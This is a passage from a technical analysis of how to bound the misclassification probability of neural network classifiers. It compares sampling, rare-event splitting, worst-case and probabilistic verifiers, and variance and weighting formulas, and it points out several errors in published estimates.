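For a cell with no errors in $n$ draws, the exact 95% upper limit $u$ is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, by the same calculation as for a run of operational tests without failures. If there are $k$ errors, $u$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. The table compares the two limits for 1,000 draws.

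| Errors in 1,000 draws | Estimate | 95% upper limit, normal approximation | 95% upper limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.0047 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0152 | 0.0169 |

The normal approximation is about a tenth below the exact limit when a cell produces ten errors, and little more than half the exact limit when it produces a single error. Most cells in a fine partition produce no errors, and the approximation fails for them.

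An exact limit of 1 in 10,000 requires nearly 30,000 error-free draws, the same as the number of operational tests it would require, but the draws need only computing time.

### Splitting for rare failures

For image data, Dong and colleagues replaced simple sampling with adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) had adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The method uses the classifier's margin, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any other label. The margin is negative when the classifier makes an error and slightly positive when it comes close to making one.

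Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 inputs from a cell and the classifier gets them all right. The program keeps the 100 inputs with the smallest margins, which all lie below, say, 4.0. It copies each of them ten times and moves the copies around the cell at random, rejecting any move that takes a margin above 4.0. This gives 1,000 new inputs from the part of the cell where the margin is below 4.0, a part that makes up about a tenth of the cell. The program repeats the procedure, and the smallest tenth of the margins now lie below 2.1. After a third round they lie below 0.7. In the fourth set of 1,000 inputs, 230 have negative margins. The estimated failure probability is

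$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.23 = 0.00023$$

A simple sample of 1,000 inputs from the same cell would contain no errors 79% of the time.

Dong and colleagues compare simple sampling with splitting for a failure probability of $1/n_1$. Simple sampling needs on the order of $n_1$ draws, while splitting needs about $n_3 \log n_1$, where $n_3$ is the number of inputs at each level. For a failure probability of one in a million, simple sampling takes 100 million draws to get a standard error of 10%. Splitting would take six levels of 5,400 inputs, or 32,400 in total, if all the copies were independent. But each copy starts in the same place as its parent and has to move many times before it is nearly independent. The classifier must run after every move. With 100 moves per copy, the total is about 2.7 million runs, still 37 times fewer than simple sampling needs.

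Dong and colleagues report that evaluating one norm ball takes 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. At that speed, evaluating a ball around each of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would take 4.7 days.

Splitting can miss failures and make the estimate too low. If the classifier errs in two separate regions of the cell and large margins surround one of them, the copies may all move towards the other. In a cell without errors, the margins stop falling before they reach zero, so the user has to choose a probability at which to end the run. Neither problem affects the exact limit from simple sampling, which holds wherever in the cell the failures lie.

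An assessor probably doesn't need such small probabilities either. The difference between a cell that fails once in a million inputs and one that fails once in a billion has no practical effect on a claim that the pmi is below 1 in 1,000. For such a cell, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure probability is enough, and simple sampling can establish that.

### What a proof settles

A worst-case verifier searches a cell for any input on which another label scores at least as high as the correct one. Each possible result corresponds to a range for the cell's failure probability.

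| Answer | Cell failure probability |
|---|---|
| Proof that no such input exists | 0 |
| Counterexample | Above 0 and at most 1 |
| No answer within the time limit | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

A proof is the best evidence an assessor can get about a cell, provided the cell's label is correct, because it leaves no sampling error and holds for any distribution of inputs within the cell. A counterexample is much less informative. The network's scores change continuously, so inputs very close to the counterexample are also misclassified, but they could make up a trillionth of the cell or half of it. The assessor still has to sample the cell to estimate how much of it is misclassified.

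Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters but often run out of time on much smaller ones. They ran five leading verifiers on two established benchmarks with a limit of six minutes per problem. Each verifier solved between 35 and 47 of the 90 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, and between 3 and 20 of the 30 problems with convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

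One of the five, α,β-CROWN, took an average of 225 seconds per MNIST problem, including those on which it timed out. At that rate, one machine would take 156 days to process the 60,000 MNIST training images.

Dong and colleagues note that the regions verifiers can prove robust are normally smaller than the cells of their model. The MNIST network in Tramèr and colleagues' study is an exception, since proofs of its robustness extend beyond the Liverpool radius. Some networks can therefore be proved robust over regions of the required size, but an assessor who receives a finished network cannot count on this.

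### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, cannot fully check its entrants because nobody knows the right answer to most of its problems. Troxell and colleagues explain that the organisers take a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerance. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the organisers assume the network is robust.

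Troxell and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. In one design, the first layers of the network map every input in the ball to the same point, so the output cannot vary however complicated the later layers are. In another, they calculated the exact distance from an image to the nearest input that the network gets wrong, and set the ball's radius just below that distance. They gave the five verifiers 225 such problems, all with the correct answer "robust", and set a limit of ten minutes each.

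| Verifier | Robust (correct) | Not robust (false) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Three verifiers gave eight false answers in total. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerance, for example when the ball's radius was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest error. For 22 of the problems, the answer treated as correct comes from a numerical search instead of a proof, but none of the eight false answers were on those problems. The problems were deliberately hard, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary networks. A timeout is not evidence of a fault in the network, since all 166 timeouts and unknown results occurred on problems whose answer was "robust".

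A false counterexample does little harm in a reliability assessment, because the assessor would then sample the cell, but a false proof would set a cell's failure probability to 0 when the classifier makes errors there. Troxell and colleagues found a bug of this kind in a separate test on networks that were not robust. To check an image of a 7, a verifier has to determine whether the network labels any input in the ball as a 0, as a 1, and so on for every other digit. Under certain settings, one popular verifier reported only the result of the last check. It could find an input that the network labelled 1, fail to find one that the network labelled 9, and report that the network was robust. The developers have since fixed the bug.

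Sampling the cells marked as proved helps guard against such bugs and takes little computation. A single error shows that a proof is false, and 1,000 draws have at least a 95% chance of finding one if the true failure probability is 0.003 or more.

### Partly verified cells

A verifier may prove that the classifier is correct in part of a cell and leave the rest undecided. If the proof covers a fraction $c$ of the cell's volume and inputs are spread evenly over the cell, the classifier can be wrong on at most the remaining inputs:

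$$\lambda_i \le 1 - c$$

Dong and colleagues write that the failure probability "can be conservatively set as the proportion of the robust region covered", which is $c$. This is a slip, because the conservative value is $1 - c$. Using $c$ gives 0.90 instead of 0.10 for a cell that is 90% proved, which is needlessly pessimistic, and 0.10 instead of 0.90 for a cell that is 10% proved, which is not conservative.

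The assessor can tighten the limit by sampling only the unproved part of the cell. If a fraction $c$ of the cell is proved and $u$ is the upper limit on the failure probability in the rest, the limit for the whole cell is $(1-c)\,u$. For example, if 90% of the cell is proved and 1,000 draws from the rest produce no errors, $u$ is 0.003 and the limit for the cell is 0.1 × 0.003, or 0.0003. Reaching the same limit without a proof would take about 10,000 draws.

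Partial proofs help on a square but hardly at all in pixel space. Suppose a verifier proves a ball of radius 0.1 inside an MNIST ball of radius 0.3. The proof covers a third of the range of each of the 784 pixels, so

$$c = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{784} \approx 10^{-374}$$

and the failure probability could still be almost 1. Even a proof out to a radius of 0.299 covers only 7% of the ball, although in two dimensions the same proof would cover 99.3%. In a space with so many coordinates, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, where proofs are hardest to obtain.

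### Bounding the probability itself

Probabilistic verifiers calculate how often the network is wrong in a region, rather than checking whether it is ever wrong there. Most recent verifiers use branch and bound, which divides a problem into parts, proves what it can about each, and further divides any part that remains unresolved.

In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks Using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) bound the failure probability by dividing the input space into pieces. Suppose the correct label of a cell is red, and the classifier labels the left 70% of the cell red and the rest green. Their program halves the cell and proves that the classifier is correct throughout the left half, so the failure probability is at most 0.5. It then halves the right half and proves that the classifier is wrong throughout the rightmost quarter of the cell,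 so the failure probability is at least 0.25. After two more divisions the range is 0.25 to 0.3125, which contains the true value of 0.30. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) divides the network's behaviour instead. It suits networks made of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The program picks a neuron whose signal could have either sign and treats the two cases as separate branches. Within each branch that neuron is linear, which makes it easier to bound the network's output with linear functions. The program uses these functions to bound the probability that an input falls in the branch and the network classifies it correctly. It adds up the bounds for all the branches, then splits the branch whose bounds are furthest apart.

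Wang and Tsiotras tested two versions of BaB-prob by adding Gaussian noise to correctly classified inputs. Each version had 120 seconds to determine whether the network's classification stayed correct with a probability of at least 0.95. They also ran the program by Boetius and colleagues on the same problems. The table gives the share of problems solved. For BaB-prob, each row shows the result of the better version.

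| Network | Input coordinates | Dividing the input space | BaB-prob | Average time, BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 92% | 48% | 64 s |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% | 1 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33% | 100% | 0.25 s |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
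| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% | 57 s |

Dividing the input space works better than BaB-prob for inputs with very few coordinates, but worse for images. On a benchmark with four coordinates, the program by Boetius and colleagues decided every problem, taking 0.08 seconds on average. At that rate, it would take about 83 minutes to process the 62,500 cells of the Siemens square, roughly twice as long as the Liverpool group's sampling took.

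Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob always reaches the correct answer eventually for ReLU networks, assuming that the program calculates the probability of each branch exactly. Exact calculation was too slow in their experiments, so they estimated these probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, with a confidence above 0.9999 on nearly all problems. The result is then a statistical claim, which simple sampling can support with far less computation. If the classifier gets 180 random draws right in a row, the assessor can be 99.99% confident that it is correct with a probability of at least 0.95. A network that is right 96% of the time would need several thousand draws to support the same claim, which still takes little computation.

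The 0.95 threshold is also far too low for a reliability claim, because a classifier that only just met it in every cell would have a pmi of 0.05.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to dividing the input space but choose the cuts more carefully. Their program samples a region, keeps mainly the points near the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree cuts the region into boxes that roughly follow the boundary. A verifier then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The program then divides the most probable undecided box.

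On nine ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, the gap between the bounds was 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds. An earlier tool, ProbStar, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 after 145 to 747 seconds, and basic branch-and-bound did not finish any of the nine networks in two hours. A controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, was much harder. In four tests, the gaps were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65. The program took 13 to 34 seconds, but it ignored any box with a probability below 0.001, so more time would not have narrowed the gaps unless the user had lowered that limit.

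The best of these results, a gap of 0.015, shows that one ACAS Xu network behaves unsafely on at most 1.5% of inputs. About 200 draws without an error would give the same limit with 95% confidence. The bounds from Li and colleagues do not depend on chance in sampling, which is an advantage if a regulator insists on a proof. But for an assessor who already accepts a statistical bound on the pmi, they require a lot of computation for a weak limit.

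### Uniform inputs and natural variation

To sample a cell, the assessor has to decide how operational inputs are distributed within it. Dong and colleagues assume a uniform distribution, but would use another if there were evidence for it. This assumption does little harm on the Siemens square, because their smooth profile is almost flat within a cell.

A uniform draw in pixel space changes every pixel independently and looks like fine speckle, whereas changes in lighting and blur affect many pixels together. In a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 0.1, each of the 3,072 coordinates changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.058. Most of these changes cancel out, so the shift in the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If a passing cloud darkens every pixel by 0.1, the image is still just inside the ball, but its average brightness has moved by 96 standard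 deviations, so no feasible number of uniform draws would include such an image.

Blur often takes an image out of the ball. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours on either side changes the pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge by a third, which is more than the radius for either CIFAR-10 (0.100) or MNIST (0.300). Weaker blur stays inside the ball, but it changes the image only along edges, a pattern that independent pixel noise would almost never produce.

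The error in the cell failure probability can be large. Suppose half of the operational inputs in a ball differ from the central image mainly in brightness, and the classifier gets 1% of those wrong. If it handles speckle perfectly, the true cell failure probability is 0.005, but uniform sampling gives an estimate of 0 and an upper limit that shrinks towards 0 as the assessor draws more inputs. Uniform sampling can also overestimate the failure probability if the classifier is sensitive to speckle that a good camera rarely produces.

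Multiplying by a factor, as for uncertain operational profiles, does not solve this. Images that differ only in brightness lie along a line, which takes up none of the ball's volume, so no finite factor is large enough.

A proof over the whole ball avoids the problem because it covers every lighting change and every blur that stays inside the ball. Li and colleagues' method can also handle Gaussian noise in which the coordinates vary together, but they tested it on at most nine inputs. Sampling is easier to adapt because simple Monte Carlo works with any distribution a program can draw from. An assessor could draw a brightness change, a degree of blur and some camera noise, apply them to the central image, and count the errors as before. The exact limit of $3/n$ would still hold for a run without errors, but only for the chosen mixture of changes. The assessor would need measurements from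 the actual camera and site to determine how often each change occurs.

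## Combining the cells into a bound with a confidence level

The estimated pmi is the sum of each cell's weight multiplied by its failure probability. The weights and failure probabilities are both uncertain, so to claim an upper bound, the assessor also has to work out how far the estimate could be from the true pmi.

### The variance of the weighted sum

Dong and colleagues treat every weight and every failure probability as an independent unknown. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the estimate is

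$$E[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} E[Op_i]\,E[\lambda_i]$$

A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Suppose a cell's weight has mean $a$ and variance $A$, and its failure probability has mean $b$ and variance $B$. The mean squares are then $A + a^2$ and $B + b^2$, and the variance of the product is

$$(A + a^2)(B + b^2) - a^2b^2 = a^2B + b^2A + AB$$

The first term comes from sampling inside the cell, the second from estimating the weight, and the third is usually tiny. For example, a cell with a weight of 0.000032 (standard deviation 0.0000008) and 30 errors in 1,000 draws adds 0.00000096 to the pmi, with a standard deviation of 0.00000017. Sampling inside the cell accounts for about 98% of the variance.

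Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the whole sum, $V[\lambda]$, is the total over all cells. If many cells contribute and none dominates, the sum is close to a normal distribution, which gives the upper bound

$$E[\lambda] + z\sqrt{V[\lambda]}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence and 1.645 for 95%.

All three published bounds bear out the suspicion that the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

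| Dataset | Published bound | Bound if the column holds standard deviations | Bound if it holds variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse synthetic data | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

Rounding in the published figures can account for the small differences in the last two rows.

### Errors that cells share

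The bound for the Siemens data is so close to the estimate because independent errors mostly cancel. If $m$ cells each contribute an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. If all the errors rise and fall together, it is $\sigma m$, which is $\sqrt{m}$ times as large. For 62,500 cells that factor is 250, which would raise the published standard deviation from 0.000004 to 0.001 and the bound from 0.0049 to 0.0069.

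If the errors of every pair of cells have correlation $\rho$, the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$ times the figure calculated under independence. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the true standard deviation 25 times that figure.

Dong and colleagues consider their model useful despite its independence assumption, which they point out other partition models share. The harm from this assumption depends on the source of the dependence.

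Dependence between the cell weights makes the independence formula too cautious. The weights add up to 1, so if one is too high, others must be too low. For example, two cells might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03. Moving 0.05 of the weight from one cell to the other changes the pmi by 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.0010. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0016 because it allows both weights to be too high at once.

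On a fine grid, a stronger dependence between the cell weights has the opposite effect and raises the bound. With a bandwidth of 0.2, nearly 8,000 cells lie within one bandwidth of each data point on the Siemens square, and moving the point changes all their weights together. Suppose the classifier mislabels half of the inputs in 372 cells and none elsewhere, which matches the published average, and each weight has a standard error of 1.4%. If the errors in the weights are independent, they contribute a standard deviation of 0.0000035 to the pmi. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 1.4% of the pmi, or 0.00007, and the bound rises to about 0.0050. The true standard deviation is probably between these two values, since the class boundary is several bandwidths long.

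The assessor can measure this effect with the bootstrap refits that the model already uses. They would calculate the full weighted sum for each refitted profile and take the spread of those sums, instead of recording the variance of each cell's weight. The spread then includes the effect of any correlation between neighbouring weights.

Testing the same classifier in every cell does not make the sampling errors dependent, because the true failure probabilities are fixed once training is over and the computer draws separate inputs in each cell. The shared classifier does mean that misclassifications in one cell give the assessor a reason to suspect its neighbours, and the independence assumption discards that information.

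A less obvious dependence arises when the same points are used to train the classifier and estimate the weights. If the sample happens to contain too many points from a cell, that cell's weight is too high, and the classifier is more likely to be right there because it trained on more points. The opposite happens in cells with too few points. The estimated pmi is then too low, for the same reason that training error is usually below test error. A wide bandwidth reduces this effect, and estimating the weights from a separate set of unlabelled operational data would remove it.

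None of these calculations accounts for bias, an error that pushes the estimate in one direction. Drawing more inputs doesn't remove bias; it only narrows the interval around the wrong value. A hundred wrongly labelled empty cells could lower the estimate by 0.0032, which is 800 times the published standard deviation. An assessor who can limit the possible bias to, for example, 0.001 should add that amount to the bound.

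Dependence between cells is not enough to explain why the Siemens bound lies below the test error, because even the factor of 250 gives a bound of only 0.0069, compared with a test error of 0.0180.

### Three cells, four bounds

The normal approximation also fails when a few heavily weighted cells dominate the sum. Suppose there are only three cells, their weights are known exactly, and the assessor draws 1,000 inputs from each.

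| Weight | Errors in 1,000 draws | Estimated failure probability | Contribution to the pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

The estimated pmi is 0.0016 with a standard deviation of 0.00053, which gives a 95% bound of 0.0025. The first cell adds nothing to the estimate or its standard deviation because a run without errors has an estimated error rate and variance of zero. But the exact 95% upper limit for that cell's error rate is 0.003, so the cell alone could add 0.6 × 0.003 = 0.0018 to the pmi, which is more than the whole estimate.

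This can easily produce a false bound. If the first cell's true failure probability is 0.002 and the other two estimates are exact, the pmi is 0.0028. The assessor would see no errors in the first cell 13.5% of the time, and would then claim a bound of 0.0025.

A conservative assessor can combine exact limits instead. Adding the three weighted 95% limits gives 0.0054, but each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the assessor can guarantee with only about 85% confidence that all three hold together. To guarantee 95%, the assessor uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the three cells. The limits become 0.0041, 0.0077 and 0.0191, and their weighted sum is 0.0067.

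This bound does not require the sampling errors to be independent, but it is far too loose for a fine grid. With 62,500 cells, each limit may fail only 0.00008% of the time. After 1,000 error-free draws in a cell, its limit is 0.0139. An assessor who found no errors in 62.5 million draws across the Siemens square could therefore claim only that the pmi is below 0.0139.

A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior for each cell gives an expected failure probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ errors in $n$ draws. The expected pmi for the three cells is 0.0026, and there is a 95% probability that the pmi is below 0.0042. The cell without errors now contributes to both figures.

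The assessor can also avoid combining limits by picking a cell at random according to its weight, drawing one input from it, and repeating this 3,000 times. Each draw has a probability of error equal to the pmi, so the exact limit for a single failure probability applies directly. The table assumes 5 errors because the original pmi estimate of 0.0016 implies about 4.8 on average.

| Method | Estimated pmi | 95% upper bound |
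|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Exact limits with Bonferroni correction | 0.0016 | 0.0067 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.0026 | 0.0042 |
| 3,000 draws spread according to weight, 5 errors | 0.0017 | 0.0035 |

The last method loses little precision on a fine grid. At a pmi of 0.0049, 62.5 million draws spread over the Siemens square would give a standard error of about 0.000009, roughly twice the published figure. The assessor would also not need the normal approximation for any single cell. But the method still assumes the weights and labels are correct, so any bias in them would carry over into the estimate.

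### Priors for thousands of cells

Uniform priors work tolerably for three cells but very badly for 62,500. If each cell has an independent uniform prior, the assessor is practically certain before any testing that the pmi of a flat profile lies between 0.49 and 0.51, because the average of so many independent quantities varies very little. If 1,000 draws from each cell then produce no errors, the expected pmi is 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.000004. The assessor would be almost certain that the classifier errs about once in 1,000 inputs, even though it made no errors in 62.5 million.

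Assuming that the cells are unrelated is a problem because a clean result in one cell then provides no evidence about any other. Dong and colleagues suggest that Bayesian estimators with joint priors, which describe all the unknowns together, could relax this assumption, but they do not develop such an estimator.

A later model, presented in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), has part of the required structure. It divides a language model's tasks into broad domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It treats the domains as independent but uses results in one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain. It then uses operational weights to combine the subdomain estimates into domain estimates, and those into a figure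 for the whole system.

Blocks of neighbouring cells could replace the domains in the Liverpool model. The failure probabilities of the cells in a block would come from a common distribution, which the assessor would also estimate from the test results. If nearly every cell in a block passes all its tests, the estimated distribution shifts towards low failure probabilities, which lowers the estimate for each cell.

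Sharing evidence in this way can hide an unusual cell. Suppose a classifier mislabels 3 of 10 inputs drawn from one cell, while evidence from the rest of the block gives a failure probability of 0.001 and is weighted as 100 draws. The pooled estimate is 3.1 errors in 110 draws, or 0.028, compared with 0.30 from the cell's own data. If the cell is a small failure region, the pooled estimate is about ten times too low. With 1,000 draws from each cell, the cell's own results would outweigh the shared evidence, and the risk of hiding such a region would be much smaller.

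Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use a set of plausible priors, rather than a single prior, and report the range of results. In the three-cell example, suppose each prior counts as much as two extra draws, with a mean anywhere between 0.001 and 0.5. The expected pmi then lies between 0.0016 and 0.0026. Most of that range comes from the heavy cell without errors, so more draws there would narrow the range fastest.

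Correcting the variance for related results is simpler. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a report from the AI company Anthropic does this for language model benchmarks with clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions but do not model how the groups are connected. An assessor could do the same with blocks of cells if there are enough blocks to measure how much their totals vary.

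### Estimating from a sample of cells

For images, the assessor cannot visit every cell, so the sum has to come from a sample. Dong and colleagues estimate the profile in a compressed space and build one norm ball for each of the $n$ data points. They draw $k$ of the balls at random, with replacement, and measure the classifier's failure probability in each. If $w_i$ is the estimated profile at the centre of ball $i$, their estimate and its variance are

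$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} - \hat\lambda^2\right)$$

The bracketed term is the weighted variance of the failure probabilities. With equal weights, dividing it by $k-1$ gives the squared standard error of the mean.

The formula omits the uncertainty of the weights and of the failure probability inside each ball. Dong and colleagues assume that both are negligible compared with the effect of sampling only $k$ balls. They consider this reasonable if the two estimators are reliable and $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

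If none of the sampled balls contains an error, the variance is zero again. A sample of a hundred equally weighted balls without an error would give a bound of zero, even though the classifier could misclassify every input in 3% of all the balls.

The divisor $k-1$ is also wrong when the weights are very unequal. Suppose 10 of 100 sampled balls have a weight of 100 and the other 90 have a weight of 1. The ten heavy balls carry 92% of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size, calculated as for a reweighted dataset, is about 12, but the formula still divides by 99.

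A standard approximation for a weighted average takes the unequal weights into account:

$$V \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2(\lambda_i - \hat\lambda)^2}{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\right)^2}$$

If the failure probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 regardless of weight, the standard error for the 100 balls is 0.029. The published formula gives 0.010, so the margin added to the estimate is about a third of what it should be.

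Weights become more unequal as the number of coordinates grows. If the compressed data follow a standard normal distribution in each of $d$ independent coordinates, weighting each point by its density reduces the effective sample size to $(\sqrt{3}/2)^d$ of the actual size. That is 32% with the eight coordinates Dong and colleagues use for MNIST, and 10% with the 16 they use for CIFAR-10. With real data, the weights can be more or less equal than this.

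In their trials, the weights were more uneven for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. The estimated variance for MNIST oscillated as they added balls, and the upper bound was relatively loose. They attribute both to the weights. A single heavily weighted ball can change the estimate sharply when it enters the sample. The variance estimate is unreliable for the same reason, and it can be far too small before any heavily weighted balls have been sampled. The weighted and unweighted results were closer together for CIFAR-10, whose estimated profile was flatter.

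### Counting the profile twice

The weights themselves may be a mistake. The argument below follows from the published formulas, and neither Liverpool paper discusses it.

Dong and colleagues assume that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. Common inputs therefore appear often among the data points, and balls centred on those points are already more numerous where operation is more likely. Drawing balls from this collection with equal chances takes the profile into account once. Multiplying by the estimated density takes it into account again. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches

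$$\frac{\int Op(x)^2\,\lambda(x)\,dx}{\int Op(x)^2\,dx} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \int Op(x)\,\lambda(x)\,dx$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the failure probability in the ball around $x$. The second integral is the pmi, if the balls are small enough to represent their surroundings.

Suppose the input space consists of two regions of equal volume. The first receives 90% of inputs and has a failure probability of 0.01, and the second receives 10% and has a failure probability of 0.10. The pmi is 0.009 + 0.010, or 0.019. With balls centred on data points and weighted by density, the estimate approaches

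$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.01 + 0.1^2 \times 0.10}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.011$$

The result depends on both the choice of balls and the weights.

| How the assessor chooses the balls | Weights | Result in a large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on data points | Equal | 0.019 |
| Centred on data points | Density | 0.011 |
| Spread evenly over the volume | Equal | 0.055 |
| Spread evenly over the volume | Density | 0.019 |

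If the balls are centred on points from a distribution with density $g$, the correct weight is $Op(x)/g(x)$. This gives density weights when the balls are spread evenly over the input space and equal weights when they are centred on operational data. The class weights that correct an unbalanced dataset are a simple version of this ratio.

Double weighting makes the estimate too low when the classifier is worse on rare inputs, which is to be expected because it has seen few examples of them. It can also make the estimate too high. If the two failure probabilities in the example are swapped, the pmi is 0.091 and the estimate approaches 0.099.

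If this reading of the method is correct, two of the published image results are mislabelled. Dong and colleagues run the same formulas with equal weights and call the result the average cell failure probability, meant to describe a flat profile. When the balls are centred on operational data, the equally weighted result estimates the pmi instead. For MNIST, the figure they call the pmi was much lower than the equally weighted one, so it may understate how often the classifier fails. The two figures were closer for CIFAR-10, so the choice of weights matters less there.

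A collection of real photographs leaves nearly all of pixel space empty and is densest where the profile is highest, so it samples the space unevenly. This undermines one possible defence of density weights, which is that Dong and colleagues regard the data-centred balls as a sample from the non-overlapping balls that cover the whole input space. The weights would be correct if that sample were even.

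The group's public code for MNIST, which accompanies the 2021 workshop paper, chooses cells in a slightly different way. It divides each of the eight compressed coordinates into 100 intervals, giving $10^{16}$ cells. It then lists every cell that contains a data point or one of 1,000 extra points drawn from the estimated profile. A cell appears on the list only once, however many points it contains. With $N$ points, a cell of probability $p$ is on the list with probability

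$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx Np \quad\text{when } Np \text{ is small}$$

With about 71,000 points in $10^{16}$ cells, almost every point has a cell to itself, so the listed cells are distributed according to the profile, just as the data are. Density weights would be correct if the cells were large enough that all of them were listed.

The main script calculates the density at each listed cell and the total weight of the list. It saves the densities and the failure probabilities in separate files and leaves combining them to another step. If that step divides the weighted sum by the total weight, it counts the profile twice. Leaving the sum undivided avoids this, but amounts to assuming that the classifier never mislabels an input outside the listed cells.

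## Inputs that fall outside the evaluated cells

An assessor can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the cells in an image problem. The Liverpool group's MNIST code divides the compressed space into $10^{16}$ cells. Evaluating them all at the published 0.43 seconds per cell would take about 136 million years, and the original pixel space has far more cells. The assessor must therefore assume a failure probability for every input that falls in an unevaluated cell.

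### Covering the most probable cells

Zhao and colleagues propose ranking the cells by weight and evaluating them from the top until they hold more than a chosen share of the probability, such as 99%. The remaining cells get either a worst-case failure probability of 1 or the average of the evaluated cells. If the evaluated cells hold a share $C$ of the probability and have an average failure probability of $\lambda_C$, and the rest have an average of $\lambda_R$, then

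$$\lambda = C\,\lambda_C + (1-C)\,\lambda_R$$

With $\lambda_R$ set to 1, the estimated pmi is at least $1-C$. At 99% coverage, it is at least 0.01, even for a classifier that never errs. Claiming a pmi of 1 in 1,000 requires coverage above 99.9%, and claiming 1 in 10,000 requires coverage above 99.99%.

Using the average removes the floor but assumes that inputs in unevaluated cells are as easy to classify as those in evaluated ones. The table shows the effect at 99% coverage when the evaluated cells have an average failure probability of 0.001.

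| True failure probability in the rest | True pmi | Claim using the average | Claim using the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
| 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |

The ranking puts the rarest inputs last, and the classifier is probably worse on those, so the average is likely to be too low for the cells it is assigned to.

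Labeling a few inputs would be better than making either assumption. If a person labels 29 operational inputs from the untested cells and the classifier gets them all right, the 95% upper limit on $\lambda_R$ is 0.098. The untested cells then add at most 0.001 to the pmi instead of 0.01. Collecting those inputs takes about 2,900 demands, but only the 29 need labels. The calculation still depends on $C$, which comes from the estimated operational profile.

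### Coverage in the image trials

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues evaluated the top 170,000 cells for MNIST and the top 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the published speeds, this takes about 20 hours and 43 hours respectively. They do not state what share of the probability these cells held.

The estimated pmi was 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.2344 for CIFAR-10. If untested cells were counted as failing, these estimates imply coverage of at least 96.3% for MNIST and 76.6% for CIFAR-10.

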